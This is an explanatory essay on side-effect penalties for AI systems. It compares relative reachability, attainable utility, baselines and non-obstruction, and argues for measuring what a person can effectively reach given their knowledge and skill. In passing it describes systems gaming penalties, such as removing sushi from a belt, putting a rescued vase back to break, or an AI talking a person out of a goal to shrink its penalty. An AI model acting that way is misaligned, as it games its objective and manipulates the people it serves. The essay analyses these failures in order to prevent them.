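# What another person can effectively reach: knowledge, skill and planning limits in side-effect penalties

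## Reachability and side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty is a cost that designers add to an AI system's objective for changes that its task did not call for. Most work on these penalties is in reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to states or actions. The system then learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as it can. Reward functions nearly always leave things out. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room will rarely think to mention a vase in the way, and if the reward function omits the vase, the robot will choose its route without regard for it.

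Listing every unwanted change is impractical outside narrow settings, so many researchers instead use a general penalty for the loss of options. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this by treating the design of an objective as a game in rounds, in which designers supply a reward function, watch what the system does and then correct the function. A factory robot that drives to the wrong place does little harm because the next correction deals with it, but if the robot breaks an expensive machine that the corrected objective needs, the correction comes too late. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected objective will be, but if the system can still achieve a wide range of goals, the intended one is probably among them.

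This argument covers what the AI system could still do, which is a poor guarantee of what anyone else could do. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still fetch the object, so it has lost no options, but a shorter person can no longer reach it.

Losses of this sort can be common even when nobody intends them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated user on a grid with movable boxes. The assistant's objective included nothing about a second simulated person, a bystander with their own goals. The researchers measured the bystander's influence by how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state of the grid some steps later, and compared this with the same quantity under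 a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts. We can infer little about real offices or homes from so wide a range, and the simulated people never adapted to being obstructed.

### Relative reachability

The measure from which most later work starts is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built in two stages. They first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

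R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps from x to y under π, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ is a number below one that multiplies a goal's value for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99, a state ten steps away has about 0.90, and a state that no policy ever reaches has 0. One can compute R backwards from the target. R(y; y) is 1, and for any other state R is γ times the average reachability of y from the next state, under the action that makes that average highest. If γ is exactly 1, delay doesn't matter and R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

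The penalty then compares the present state s with a baseline s′, the situation against which the designer decides what has been lost:

d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Each state contributes its lost reachability to d. Gains count as zero, so a system cannot offset a broken vase by making other states easier to reach. At every step the system receives its task reward minus λ · d, where λ sets how heavily side effects weigh. A robot can therefore still break eggs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette is high enough. Choosing λ is itself difficult, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed value with one that the system recalibrates as it runs.

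Averaging over states makes the measure reflect the size of an effect. An older penalty checked only whether the system could return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase counted as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both in a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the system can move it again. Neither route allows an exact return to the start, so the older penalty was at its maximum either way. The system trained with that penalty took the shortest route, and the one trained with relative reachability took the longer one.

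Tracking each state separately also has an advantage over measures of total influence, such as the one Yang and colleagues used. Krakovna and colleagues point out that total influence can stay the same when one option replaces another. For example, a system that replaced someone's dinner with a vase might leave total influence unchanged.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. It penalises each action by the average change, up or down, in how much of those rewards the AI system could still collect, compared with doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to large simulated worlds. With a single randomly generated auxiliary function, it cut side effects on four tasks by between a quarter and almost three quarters, relative to the same learner without a penalty.

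Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible to compute beyond toy grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require the acting system to observe the state, which a system in an open-ended environment cannot fully do. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative selection of states, with weights for those that matter more. A natural way to do this is to use goals, where a goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. For example, the goal "the cupboard is open" includes every state in which the cupboard is open, however the rest of the room is arranged.

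### The choice of baseline

The baseline determines which losses the system is penalized for. The starting state is the simplest choice, but it fails as soon as anything else in the world changes. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, no state containing the dish can be reached and the penalty rises, so the trained system took the dish off the belt. This problem matters even more for a measure of other people's options, because people use up their own options all the time, and a system that prevented this would be intolerable.

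An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with the one the world would be in had the system never acted, since the customer eats in that world too. But this baseline caused a problem in a second test, where the system earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell off the end. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so with discounted reachability the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, behavior known as offsetting.

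The stepwise inaction baseline branches off from the previous step and compares the result of the last action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. Each action is then penalized only once, when it earns its reward, and relative reachability with this baseline behaved well in all three grids. This comparison alone misses delayed harm. If the system sets a vase on a belt that will break it two steps later, the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison. To catch the harm, the designer has to run both branches forward with the system idle and compare them along the way.

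Stepwise inaction remains a common baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it, partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that it removes the incentive for desirable offsetting along with the undesirable kind. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping is penalized immediately for the vase that the wind would knock over, and gets no credit for closing the door behind it. Doing nothing is also a strange safety standard for a system that is driving a car. Both problems also apply when the penalty concerns a person's options.

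### From the system's actions to the person's

So far R has described what the AI system could reach, and Turner and colleagues state outright that their method neither assumes nor models another agent. The missing piece is in Klassen and colleagues, who work in classical planning, where every action has a certain outcome. In their definition, a goal is achievable by agent i in state s if there is a sequence consisting only of agent i's actions that leads from s to a state in the goal. The restriction to agent i's own actions is what registers the high shelf as a loss. They assume two phases: the acting system finishes its plan, and only then does the other agent begin, much as roommates cook one after another in a shared kitchen. (Their goal and policy side effects, which build on this definition, bear on skill and planning.)

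Putting this restriction into the earlier formula gives the physical reachability of a goal G for the person, that is, how soon and how surely the best possible use of the person's own actions could reach it, whatever the person knows:

R_person(s; G) = max over the person's policies π of E[γ^N]

N now counts the steps until the first state in G, with the AI system idle throughout. In a deterministic world with γ at 1, reachability is 1 if the person can achieve the goal in the sense of Klassen and colleagues, and 0 otherwise. The penalty is a weighted sum of the losses over goals. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a goal's weight could represent either the probability that the person will want it or the importance of leaving them free to choose it, even if they probably will not. Both readings use some information about human preferences, and this is arguably unavoidable. In an interview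 on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said it is probably impossible to build a measure that is both useful and neutral about what people value.

### Two locked cupboards

In this example, a room has two cupboards, A and B, each with a four-digit lock that has 10,000 possible codes. Each attempt takes one step, and γ is 0.99. The person can open A only by reading a note with its code or by trying codes one after another. Nobody knows the code for B.

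Physical reachability is 0.99 for both A and B. The maximum runs over every rule that assigns actions to states, and the lock's code is part of the state, so one such rule is to dial the lock's actual code, which opens B at the first attempt. B also meets the definition of achievability, which requires only that a suitable sequence exist, since some sequence of four digits opens it. Suppose the penalty gives the goals "A is open" and "B is open" a weight of one half each. The penalty before scaling by λ is then 0.495 if the AI system welds A shut, 0.495 if it welds B shut, and zero if it throws away the note.

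Taking the maximum over policies caused few problems in the original setting. The system that Krakovna and colleagues describe receives the full state at every step, so it could follow the best policy that relies on full sight. Their program also treated each state as unreachable until the system's own experience included a path to it, so the estimate reflected what the system had found out. Neither condition holds when the person's actions replace the system's, because the person does not see the digits inside the lock and no log of the person's experience feeds the estimate. The maximum also selects the best course of action however long it is, so the solved state of a sliding puzzle that takes forty exact moves counts as reachable for anyone who can push the tiles.

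### Three values for the same goal

Three values describe how well a person can reach a goal. The full-sight value is what the best policy achieves when it can respond to the true state, and it measures physical reachability. The history value is what the best policy achieves under partial observability, where the person sees only part of the state of the world. Such a policy can depend only on the observation history, which is everything the person has seen and done so far. The actual value is what the person would achieve with the policy they would really follow if they wanted the goal, and it measures effective reachability. To estimate the actual value, the AI system needs a person model, which predicts how the person would act for each goal they might have.

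Let b(s) be the true frequency of state s among the situations that look the same to the person at the outset. Then

average of full-sight value ≥ average of history value ≥ average of actual value

where each average weights the states by b(s). With full sight, a different plan can serve each state, whereas without it a single rule has to serve all the states that look alike. That gives the first inequality. The second holds because the person's real policy is itself one of the policies that depend on observation history, and so cannot beat the best of them on average.

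Researchers in planning under partial observability have long used the first inequality as a computational shortcut. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the fully observed value, averaged over states, as an upper bound on the value of the true problem. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that assuming the uncertainty lasts for only one step gives a tighter bound.

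*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) shows how loose these bounds can be with a two-state guessing game. The state is x or y with equal probability. A correct guess earns 1 and ends the game. The player may also wait, in which case the state flips with probability 0.2. Waiting reveals nothing, so the player can do no better than guess at once, for a value of 0.5. The table gives the values calculated for the same game at γ = 0.99 by pretending that the player can see the state to various degrees.

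| What the player supposedly sees | Value |
|---|---|
| The state, from the start | 1 |
| The state, after the first step | 0.99 |
| The state, one step late | 0.79 |
| The state, two steps late | 0.67 |
| Nothing (the real game) | 0.5 |

Designers often can't do better than a bound of this kind because, as Krale and colleagues note, finding the optimal policy under partial observability is undecidable in general. An upper bound on the history value is also an upper bound on effective reachability, so a penalty that uses one will still overstate what the person can reach, though by less than a penalty based on physical reachability would.

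The full-sight value is the highest of the three in every state and on average, but the order of the other two holds only on average. In a version of the guessing game where the state is x six times in ten, the best policy guesses x and scores 0.6, while a person who always guesses y scores 0.4. But when the state is y, the person scores 1 and the best policy scores 0. The same can happen with cupboard B. A person who tries 7351 first, for no reason, will open the lock in one step if that is the code, while someone who counts up from 0000 would need 7,352 attempts. If all codes are equally likely, neither order is better.

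If a person does better than the supposed best history-based policy in one trial, the designer therefore need not worry. If the person keeps doing better over many trials, either the frequencies b(s) are wrong or the person has seen something that the model of their observations leaves out.

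## Why an option a person cannot use should count for less

Designers protect a person's options because the person may later want some of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If the person would fail to get something even if they wanted it, keeping it available does little for them, so the AI system's penalty for removing it should be smaller.

We can write this as an expected loss by putting effective reachability, E, in place of physical reachability in the weighted penalty. The weight p(G) is the chance that the person comes to want goal G, and s and s′ are again the present state and the baseline:

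expected loss = sum over goals G of p(G) · max(E(s′; G) − E(s; G), 0)

When the AI system makes G impossible, G contributes p(G) · E(s′; G). Ignoring delay, a goal the person would reach half the time therefore contributes half as much as one they would certainly reach.

The argument assumes that an option matters only because someone might use it, but people also care about things they will never use. Someone who can't walk may still be glad that there is a footpath through a nearby wood. Having the path there is a separate goal, which they achieve as long as everyone leaves the path alone. The discount applies only to the goal of walking along it.

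### Errors in both directions

Suppose that reading the note in the room with the two locked cupboards takes one step. A person can then open cupboard A in two steps, so its effective reachability is 0.99², or about 0.98. Without a note, they have to work through the codes. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, the average of γ^N is 0.0099. This is the effective reachability of cupboard B, and of A once the note is gone. The table compares the resulting penalties with the earlier physical ones, using the same weights.

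| What the AI system does | Penalty from physical reachability | Penalty from effective reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Welds A shut | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| Welds B shut | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Throws away the note | 0 | 0.485 |

Physical counting therefore assigns no penalty for throwing away the note and too large a penalty for welding B. If the system can finish its task only by doing one or the other, these errors together make throwing away the note the lower-penalty choice, and the person loses the one cupboard they could open.

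The second error gets worse as useless options multiply. With one cupboard like A and a hundred like B, all equally weighted, physical counting makes the total penalty for losing the hundred a hundred times the penalty for losing A. A designer who finds the system too cautious will lower λ, which also weakens the protection of A. With effective reachability, the total penalty for losing the hundred is about the same as for losing A.

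In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can save time by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. Anyone who cares only about the rough quantity of water can refill the bucket, but nobody can put back the same molecules. Armstrong argues that nearly everything we do permanently closes off many possibilities, so a system that avoided all such losses would do nothing.

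Discounting for inability removes part of this problem. Nobody could have filled the bucket with a million particular molecules from the pool, so the kick incurs no penalty for making that impossible. But the person could have kept the water that was already there by leaving the bucket alone. Effective reachability for keeping that water is 1 before the kick and 0 after it, whether the bucket holds ordinary water or, in Armstrong's example, the water from a dead husband's last bath. The penalty can differ between these cases only if the goal is weighted differently. In a comment on the post, Krakovna suggested that a system could infer some of what people value, and so the weights, from the state in which it finds the world.

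### Cannot and would not

To find E(s; G), we suppose that the person has goal G and predict how far they would get. For example, two people each have a jar of olives in the kitchen. One dislikes olives, and the other loves them but has hands too weak to turn the lid. Both jars will stay closed, so a measure based on what people are likely to do would treat them alike. If we instead suppose that both people want to eat the olives, the first person's option keeps its full value and the second person's loses most of it.

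Political philosophers have a strong reason to keep desire out of such measures. If freedom depended on preferences, a prisoner could become freer by ceasing to want to leave. Dowding and van Hees (2007) trace this argument to Isaiah Berlin in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, but they argue that leaving preferences out altogether also has counter-intuitive results.

The AI system could reduce its penalty for a loss by talking the person out of a goal. The supposition prevents this from affecting E, but it can still affect p(G) if the system keeps updating its estimate of what the person wants. Fixing the weights before the system starts to act would prevent that. So would interpreting the weights instead as the importance of leaving the person free to choose.

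It is sometimes hard to tell whether a person is unable to do something or unwilling. Suppose someone wants cupboard B open but gives up after trying fifty codes. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, uses a simple test under which a person is at liberty to do something if they would do it were they to try. He notes that the test does not settle cases where success would require a terrible sacrifice. The same question arises for a person model, which needs a convention about how strongly the person wants the goal. One workable convention is that they want it as much as people usually want things of that kind, so giving up after fifty codes counts as a limit on what they can reach. If we instead assume they would endure anything for it, the estimate moves back toward physical reachability.

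Non-obstruction, one of the concepts that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyze, is a close relative. An AI system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves the person no worse off for any of them:

V(G; on) ≥ V(G; off) for every goal G in the set

V is the value for G that the person would actually attain by following the policy pol(G), where pol is a function that takes a goal and returns the person's policy for pursuing it. Because pol is supposed to reflect the person's cognitive abilities, pol(G) need not be the perfect play that physical reachability assumes, even though it is usually explained as the person's best plan for G. Non-obstruction therefore agrees with effective reachability in counting the person's limits and ignoring their present wishes.

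The two differ in how they treat a loss. Non-obstruction applies to each goal separately, so a large gain on one can't offset a loss on another. It usually includes a small tolerance so that trivial losses don't count as violations. When the system welds cupboard B shut, V falls from 0.0099 to 0, which a tolerance of 0.01 allows.

The definition of pol matters a great deal because, if we assume that people play perfectly, a system can satisfy the condition while leaving them helpless. Suppose it moves some medicine from an open shelf into cupboard B. A perfect player would dial the right code at once and lose only a step or so, but anyone else would lose the medicine.

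### Whether ignorance reduces freedom

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether someone who doesn't know how to do something is free to do it. Cato Unbound's *On the Promotion of Liberty* (2010) gives the usual distinction between negative liberty, which a person has when nobody opposes their doing something, and effective liberty, which also requires the capacity to do it. This definition of effective liberty doesn't specify whether capacity includes knowledge.

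Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have turned the negative view into a measure. According to *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022), they hold that how free someone is depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents them from making. Only other people can make someone unfree on this view, which *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008) calls the "pure negative" conception. Steiner's reason is that "freedom is a social relation, not a technological one" (quoted in Garnett, 2022). His measure is F/(F + U), where F is what the person is free to do and U is what other people prevent them from doing.

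Garnett objects with a case similar to cupboard B. A prisoner sits in a cell with a combination lock that opens on 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. Nothing stops him from entering those digits, and entering them is the same act as opening the lock. Carter holds that one act described in two ways is one liberty. So Carter must accept either that the prisoner is free to open the door or that he is not free to press the buttons, and neither is believable.

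Garnett's larger argument is about how to count options. We have to add them up to say how free someone is, but any arm movement divides into endlessly many finer ones. Carter divides space and time into finite units, and Garnett replies that Carter's only reason is to make the sum possible. If we count only what the person would succeed in doing, movements no longer divide endlessly, because nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to each particle.

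The same problem affects a penalty that averages over physical states, since a finer description of the room changes how much each cupboard matters. Effective reachability helps but doesn't remove the need to choose goals carefully. Garnett himself points out that a person can easily be in Hyde Park at exactly 9:07 and 32.004 seconds by staying there from nine until ten. Counting every such instant as a separate goal would inflate the value of one ordinary visit.

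Garnett expects his opponents to reply that he has measured ability or power rather than liberty. That distinction matters little for a side-effect penalty. The negative theorists care about who is responsible for a restriction, but the penalty's baseline already accounts for responsibility by excluding whatever the AI system did not cause, so the measure of options doesn't need to.

The two camps may also partly agree about the cupboards. According to Garnett, most contemporary defenders of the negative view, including Carter, accept that ignorance is an obstacle to liberty when another agent is responsible for it. If an AI system can be such an agent, they too would say that throwing away the note reduces the person's freedom. They would disagree with Garnett about B, because nobody caused the person's ignorance of its code, so on their view nobody interferes with the person until the system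 welds the door.

Amartya Sen's capability approach, by contrast, judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite Sen as the inspiration for their measure of human power, and criticize reachability and attainable utility measures for being defined from the acting system's point of view. They define a person's capability for a goal as 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γ times the capability expected at the next step, when the person acts on a modelled policy for that goal. This is effective reachability, except that the AI system acts alongside the person instead of standing idle.

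Heitzig and Potham discount unreliable options more steeply than the expected-loss argument does. They raise each capability to a power ζ above 1, add the results over all goals and take the logarithm to base 2. Suppose one person can choose between two guaranteed outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each over two further outcomes. With ζ at 1, both have one bit of power. With ζ at 2, the first person still has one bit, but the second has zero, because each of the second person's four goals counts for only a quarter. Heitzig and Potham favor a ζ of 2 and adopt the steeper discount as an axiom, because they consider control over guaranteed outcomes worth more than control over lotteries. For a designer who only wants to limit expected losses, the proportional discount is easier to justify.

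### What people judge that someone could do

In the early 1990s Chris McCandless, who had been living alone in the Alaskan wilderness, tried to leave, but the river he had crossed earlier was in flood. He went back to his camp to wait for rescue and did not survive. A hand-operated cable car crossed the river half a mile downstream, but his map was out of date and he did not know it was there. Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips (2025) begin *Representations of what’s possible reflect others’ epistemic states* with this story and then test how people judge such cases.

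They wrote two versions of each of 16 scenarios. In one scenario, Brad and his friends get lost in the Canadian wilderness, five miles from an inhabited town. Brad knows about the town in one version and wrongly believes that they are nowhere near civilization in the other. In the first study, 420 people each read six of the scenarios, in one version or the other. For each scenario, participants listed five things that the character could do and rated how probable, moral and normal those actions would be.

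In the second study, 401 people each read eight scenarios and learned what the character did in each, for example that Brad looked for dry firewood. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that he "had to" do it. For each act, the researchers worked out the chance that an action drawn at random from the first study's lists would have a higher rating. The higher that chance, the less people agreed that the character had to do what he did. The correlation was −0.89 when the character knew the relevant fact and −0.87 when he didn't.

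The lists for the two versions could be much the same, so these figures alone don't show that knowledge makes a difference. Kirfel and colleagues therefore compared how well each version's lists predicted the judgments. For characters who knew the fact, the statistical model fit much worse without the lists from the matching version (a chi-square of 46.69) and only slightly worse without those from the other version (6.20). They report the same pattern for characters who didn't know it. Where the two versions gave different predictions for an act, the judgments tended to differ accordingly, with a correlation of −0.50.

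This is decent evidence that people take a character's knowledge into account when they think about his alternatives, but how they do so is less clear. The researchers allow that ignorance might remove actions from consideration, make them seem less likely or less normal, or change the moral judgment of the character. They also analyzed ratings and did not count how often people listed walking to the town.

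A designer can conclude that effective reachability is fairly close to what people ordinarily mean by "what he could do", so users are unlikely to find it a bizarre measure. This doesn't settle whether a penalty should use it, because the participants judged whether someone had to act as he did, which is relevant to excusing or blaming him, and not how much he would lose if an option disappeared. In a more relevant experiment, researchers would describe an AI system that dismantles the cable car and ask participants how much it has taken from a man who never knew the cable car existed. The answers might well depend on how likely he was to find it.

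### The case for physical counting

The cable car also supports counting options a person cannot yet use. McCandless could have found it by walking half a mile downstream, and a system that had removed it because he was unlikely to use it would have taken away his way out. People find notes, take lessons, ask their neighbors and call locksmiths. Counting every physically available option protects the ones they might learn to use, without requiring anyone to guess which those will be.

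It also doesn't require a model of the person. The designer has to know how the person's actions affect the world, which is already difficult, but not how the person thinks. Modeling the person adds a source of error, and a system that underestimates what people can do can become paternalistic.

Physical reachability never understates what a person can reach, since it is at least as high as effective reachability in every state. But a penalty depends on the difference between two states, so physical reachability can still understate a loss. If the system makes a goal physically impossible, both measures fall to zero and the physical loss is at least as large as the effective one, so using physical reachability errs on the side of caution. If the system leaves the goal possible but makes it harder to discover or carry out, the physical loss can be zero while the person loses nearly all ability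 to reach the goal, as with the note.

Equal treatment is a further argument for physical counting. Suppose two people share a workshop with a lathe that only one of them can operate. Physical counting treats both people alike, while effective counting gives the lathe nearly full value for the skilled person and very little for the other. Under effective counting, the system therefore incurs the smallest penalties when it takes things from the people who can do least with them.

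Garnett gives some support for a plain count in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, arguing that a liberal commitment to neutrality between values requires the sheer number of options to matter. But we can count usable options without judging which are worth having, so neutrality doesn't require counting unusable ones. Heitzig and Potham reduce the unfairness by giving the most weight to people with the least power when they add up power across people. This protects the few things the unskilled person can do, though it still gives them almost no claim on the lathe.

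A graded weight, which falls smoothly as effective reachability falls, addresses part of this case. It covers learning that the person model can predict, because looking for a crossing or taking a course is part of what the person would do if they had the goal. The discount factor needs to be chosen carefully, because with γ at 0.99, a skill that takes 500 steps to learn brings the value of the goal below 0.01, even if the person is certain to finish. With γ at 0.9999, the value stays at about 0.95. The graded weight alone does not cover learning that nobody foresees, which would need something extra, such as a minimum weight for options that look unusable.

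Grading also limits the damage when the model underestimates someone. If the true figure is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.4, the option gets half the protection it should, whereas a rule that ignored everything below 0.5 would give it none. The designer may never discover the error, because the person cannot prove the estimate wrong once the system has removed the option.

The objection about the person model still fully applies, because any discount for inability, even a gradual one, depends on an estimate of what the person knows and can do.

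## Modelling what the person knows

Someone who has forgotten the code to their own cupboard knows that some four digits would open it, and could easily dial them, but doesn't know which four to dial. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) built a theory of planning on this difference between being able to perform an action and knowing which action to perform. AI planning programs of the time treated an agent as able to bring about anything that some physically possible action would produce, as physical reachability still does. Moore's counterexample was a safe. Any normally able person can physically dial its combination, but they can't open it that way unless they know the combination or have it written down.

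### Knowing that and knowing which

On Moore's account, people plan with descriptions of actions, and they can carry out a description only if they know which action fits it. "Dial the combination of the safe" fits different movements for different combinations. "Dial 7351" fits the same movements whatever the combination is, so anyone who understands the lock can follow it, much as a computer can run a program. For a single action, Moore defines ability like this:

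Can(A, Act, P) = A knows which action Act describes, and A knows that doing it would bring about P

Part of the second condition is that A knows the action is physically possible. Moore treats skill, such as being able to play the piano, as a physical condition rather than a kind of knowledge.

He also explains why a test he finds in earlier work by McCarthy and Hayes isn't enough. Under this test, a person can achieve something if they could do an action that would achieve it. If a safe's combination is 11-22-33, anyone can dial 11-22-33, and dialing it opens the safe, so everyone would count as able to open it, whether or not they knew the combination.

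Logicians have reached a similar distinction through alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for stating what an agent can bring about whatever the other agents do. In its original form, a strategy can base each action on the full sequence of states so far, whether or not the agent could observe them, so "dial whatever code the lock has" qualifies. Later versions add a requirement. Writing s(q) for the action that a strategy s prescribes in state q, and q ~ q′ when the agent cannot tell state q from state q′, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, define strategies s for which

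s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~ q′

Logicians call these strategies uniform, and *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) imposes the same requirement. Jamroga and colleagues write that without this requirement, the logic describes what an agent might do "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

Uniformity alone doesn't solve the problem, as Jamroga and Ågotnes show in *Constructive Knowledge*. A banker sets the code of a safe to 23087. A robber stands in front of the safe, and if he types a wrong code, the vault door will close and trap him. The strategy "type 23087, whatever happens" is uniform, because it prescribes the same action in every state, and it would work. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which one, so he can't be sure of opening the safe.

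For a goal G and an actual state q, we can write the two kinds of knowledge as follows:

- Knowing that: for every state q′ ~ q, there is a uniform strategy that reaches G from q′.
- Knowing which: there is a uniform strategy that reaches G from every state q′ ~ q.

The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". The first, which philosophers call knowledge *de dicto*, allows a different successful strategy for each possible code. The second, called knowledge *de re*, requires a single strategy that succeeds for all of them.

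A designer who uses an existing program for this logic needs to check which kind of ability it computes. Jamroga and colleagues distinguish subjective ability, which requires knowing which strategy will succeed, from objective ability, which requires only that some uniform strategy succeed from the actual state. The robber has the objective ability to open the safe, and a person standing in front of cupboard B has objective ability too.

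Computing either kind of ability also takes a lot of computation. With full sight, the time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the formula. With uniform strategies, the problem is at least as hard as any in the class NP, and nobody has a fast general method for solving it. If strategies can also depend on everything the agent remembers, some versions of the problem are undecidable.

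Jamroga and colleagues therefore suggest computing bounds. The upper bound is again what the agent could achieve with full sight. For a single agent, one lower bound works backward from the goal:

1. Start with the states in which the agent knows that the goal holds.
2. Add any state in which one action would lead into the set, whichever of the states that look alike is the real one.
3. Repeat until no more states qualify.

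The agent can enforce the goal from every state in the final set, although the method may miss others. If the baseline is in this set and the goal can't be reached from the present state even with full sight, the AI system has certainly removed an ability. But these bounds can't confirm a loss of knowledge alone. Throwing away the note leaves cupboard A within reach of someone with full sight, so the upper bound doesn't change.

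Yes-or-no definitions can also treat being able to search for a code the same as having it. The person can try 0000, 0001 and so on until cupboard B opens. This strategy works whatever the code is, so the person "knows which" strategy opens B, just as they do for A when they have the note. (The backward method misses this strategy unless the model's state records which codes the person has ruled out.) In the bank vault, one wrong code ends the attempt, so the definition gives a sensible answer. Where mistakes only take time, the measure also has to reflect how long they take.

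### Searching and asking

The graded version uses a score, effective reachability, instead of asking whether a suitable strategy exists. The score is the average of γ^N under the policy the person would follow, given their observation history.

Suppose K codes are equally likely and the person tries them one at a time. They succeed on each of the attempts from 1 to K with probability 1/K, so the value is

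(γ + γ² + … + γ^K) / K = γ(1 − γ^K) / (K(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.99, this gives the following values:

| What the person knows about the code | Codes left to try | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All four digits | 1 | 0.99 |
| The first three digits | 10 | 0.95 |
| The first two digits | 100 | 0.63 |
| The first digit | 1,000 | 0.099 |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0.0099 |

Partial knowledge can matter a great deal. Suppose the lock has push buttons, and wear on four of them shows which digits the code uses. If the code uses each of them once, there are only 24 orders to try, and someone who notices the wear has a value of 0.88. A cleaning robot that replaced the worn buttons would reduce this to 0.0099, but a purely physical account of the person's options would not include this loss.

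This result depends a lot on the discount factor, as it did for the skill that takes 500 steps to learn. With γ at 0.9999, the value with no knowledge rises to 0.63, so cupboard B is nearly useless to the person only if delay matters a good deal.

People also have better ways to deal with ignorance than trying every code. Suppose the person can call someone who may know the code. The call takes five steps and yields the code with probability 0.8. If it does, the person dials the code on the sixth step, and if it doesn't, they begin the blind search:

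0.8 · γ⁶ + 0.2 · γ⁵ · 0.0099 ≈ 0.755

This is 0.235 less than if they had known the code from the start. Most of the difference comes from the chance that nobody knows the code. If the call always succeeded, the difference would be only about 0.05, so not knowing something matters little when the person can reliably find it out.

The loss from removing one source of information therefore depends on which others remain. With the note in the room, the person's value for cupboard A is 0.98. If the AI system throws away the note while the phone works, the value falls by 0.225 to 0.755. If it then disconnects the phone, the value falls by a further 0.745. In the opposite order, disconnecting the phone doesn't change the value, because the person would have used the note anyway, and throwing away the note then lowers it by 0.970. The total is the same, but an AI system that only disconnects the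 phone receives no penalty for removing the person's backup. To give the backup some value, the model has to include the chance that the person will lose the note.

Moore allows for plans that gather information on the way. At the outset, the person only has to know the first step and that after each step they will know what to do next. Someone with the note meets this condition before reading it, because they know that reading it will tell them what to dial. Someone relying on the phone call doesn't, because the call may fail. The graded version gives their plan a lower score instead of ruling it out.

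Moore also analyzes what a person needs to learn something from a test. To find out with litmus paper whether a solution is acid, someone has to see the color of the paper, know that the paper has been in the solution, and know what the color means. A person who finds a red strip on the table learns nothing about the solution unless they also know that the strip was in it and what red means.

An AI system can thus make information useless without destroying it. If it tidies the note into a drawer with twelve other slips, each with four digits on it, the person can still read every slip but no longer knows which belongs to cupboard A. If reading a slip and trying its code takes two steps, the value falls from 0.98 to about 0.87. With hundreds of slips, the loss would be much larger.

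Sometimes the necessary knowledge is spread over several people. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a gang of robbers who can pool what they know if they talk beforehand. If they can't talk, each must identify the same plan, know that the others have identified it, know that the others know this, and so on. They also describe a company that hires consultants to work out a plan that its own staff then carry out. A person model should therefore include asking a housemate or hiring an expert among the person's actions, and a change to what a housemate knows can reduce what the person can reach.

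### Ignorance, false belief and options that never come to mind

A person can lack the right code in several ways. One is ignorance, where the person considers several codes possible and knows that they don't know which is right, so they may search or ask. The model represents this with a set of states that the person can't tell apart, and a policy that must prescribe the same action in all of them until an observation distinguishes them.

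A person with a false belief plans for a world that differs from the real one. To model this, the designer predicts the person's choices from the world they believe in, then works out the results of those choices in the real world. Suppose the AI system changes the code of cupboard A, and the person still believes the old code works. They put their chance of success at 0.99, but their first attempt fails. What happens next depends on how they respond to the surprise, so a person model has to cover that response as well as the original plan.

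In the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) uses a changed password as an example of both ignorance and outdated belief. Both descriptions can be right at different times. The person wrongly believes the old password works until it fails. If they realize why it failed, they then know that they don't know the current password and can do something about it.

A false belief can be worse than ignorance if it keeps the person from testing it. Someone who wrongly believes a cupboard is locked may never try the handle, whereas someone who doesn't know whether it is locked would probably try the handle first.

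Other options don't occur to the person. Someone who doesn't know the code may not think of calling anyone. This differs from thinking the call is unlikely to succeed, because a person who considers the call can compare it with the alternatives and may decide to make it. The designer models an option that hasn't occurred to the person by leaving it out of the policy until some observation brings it to mind.

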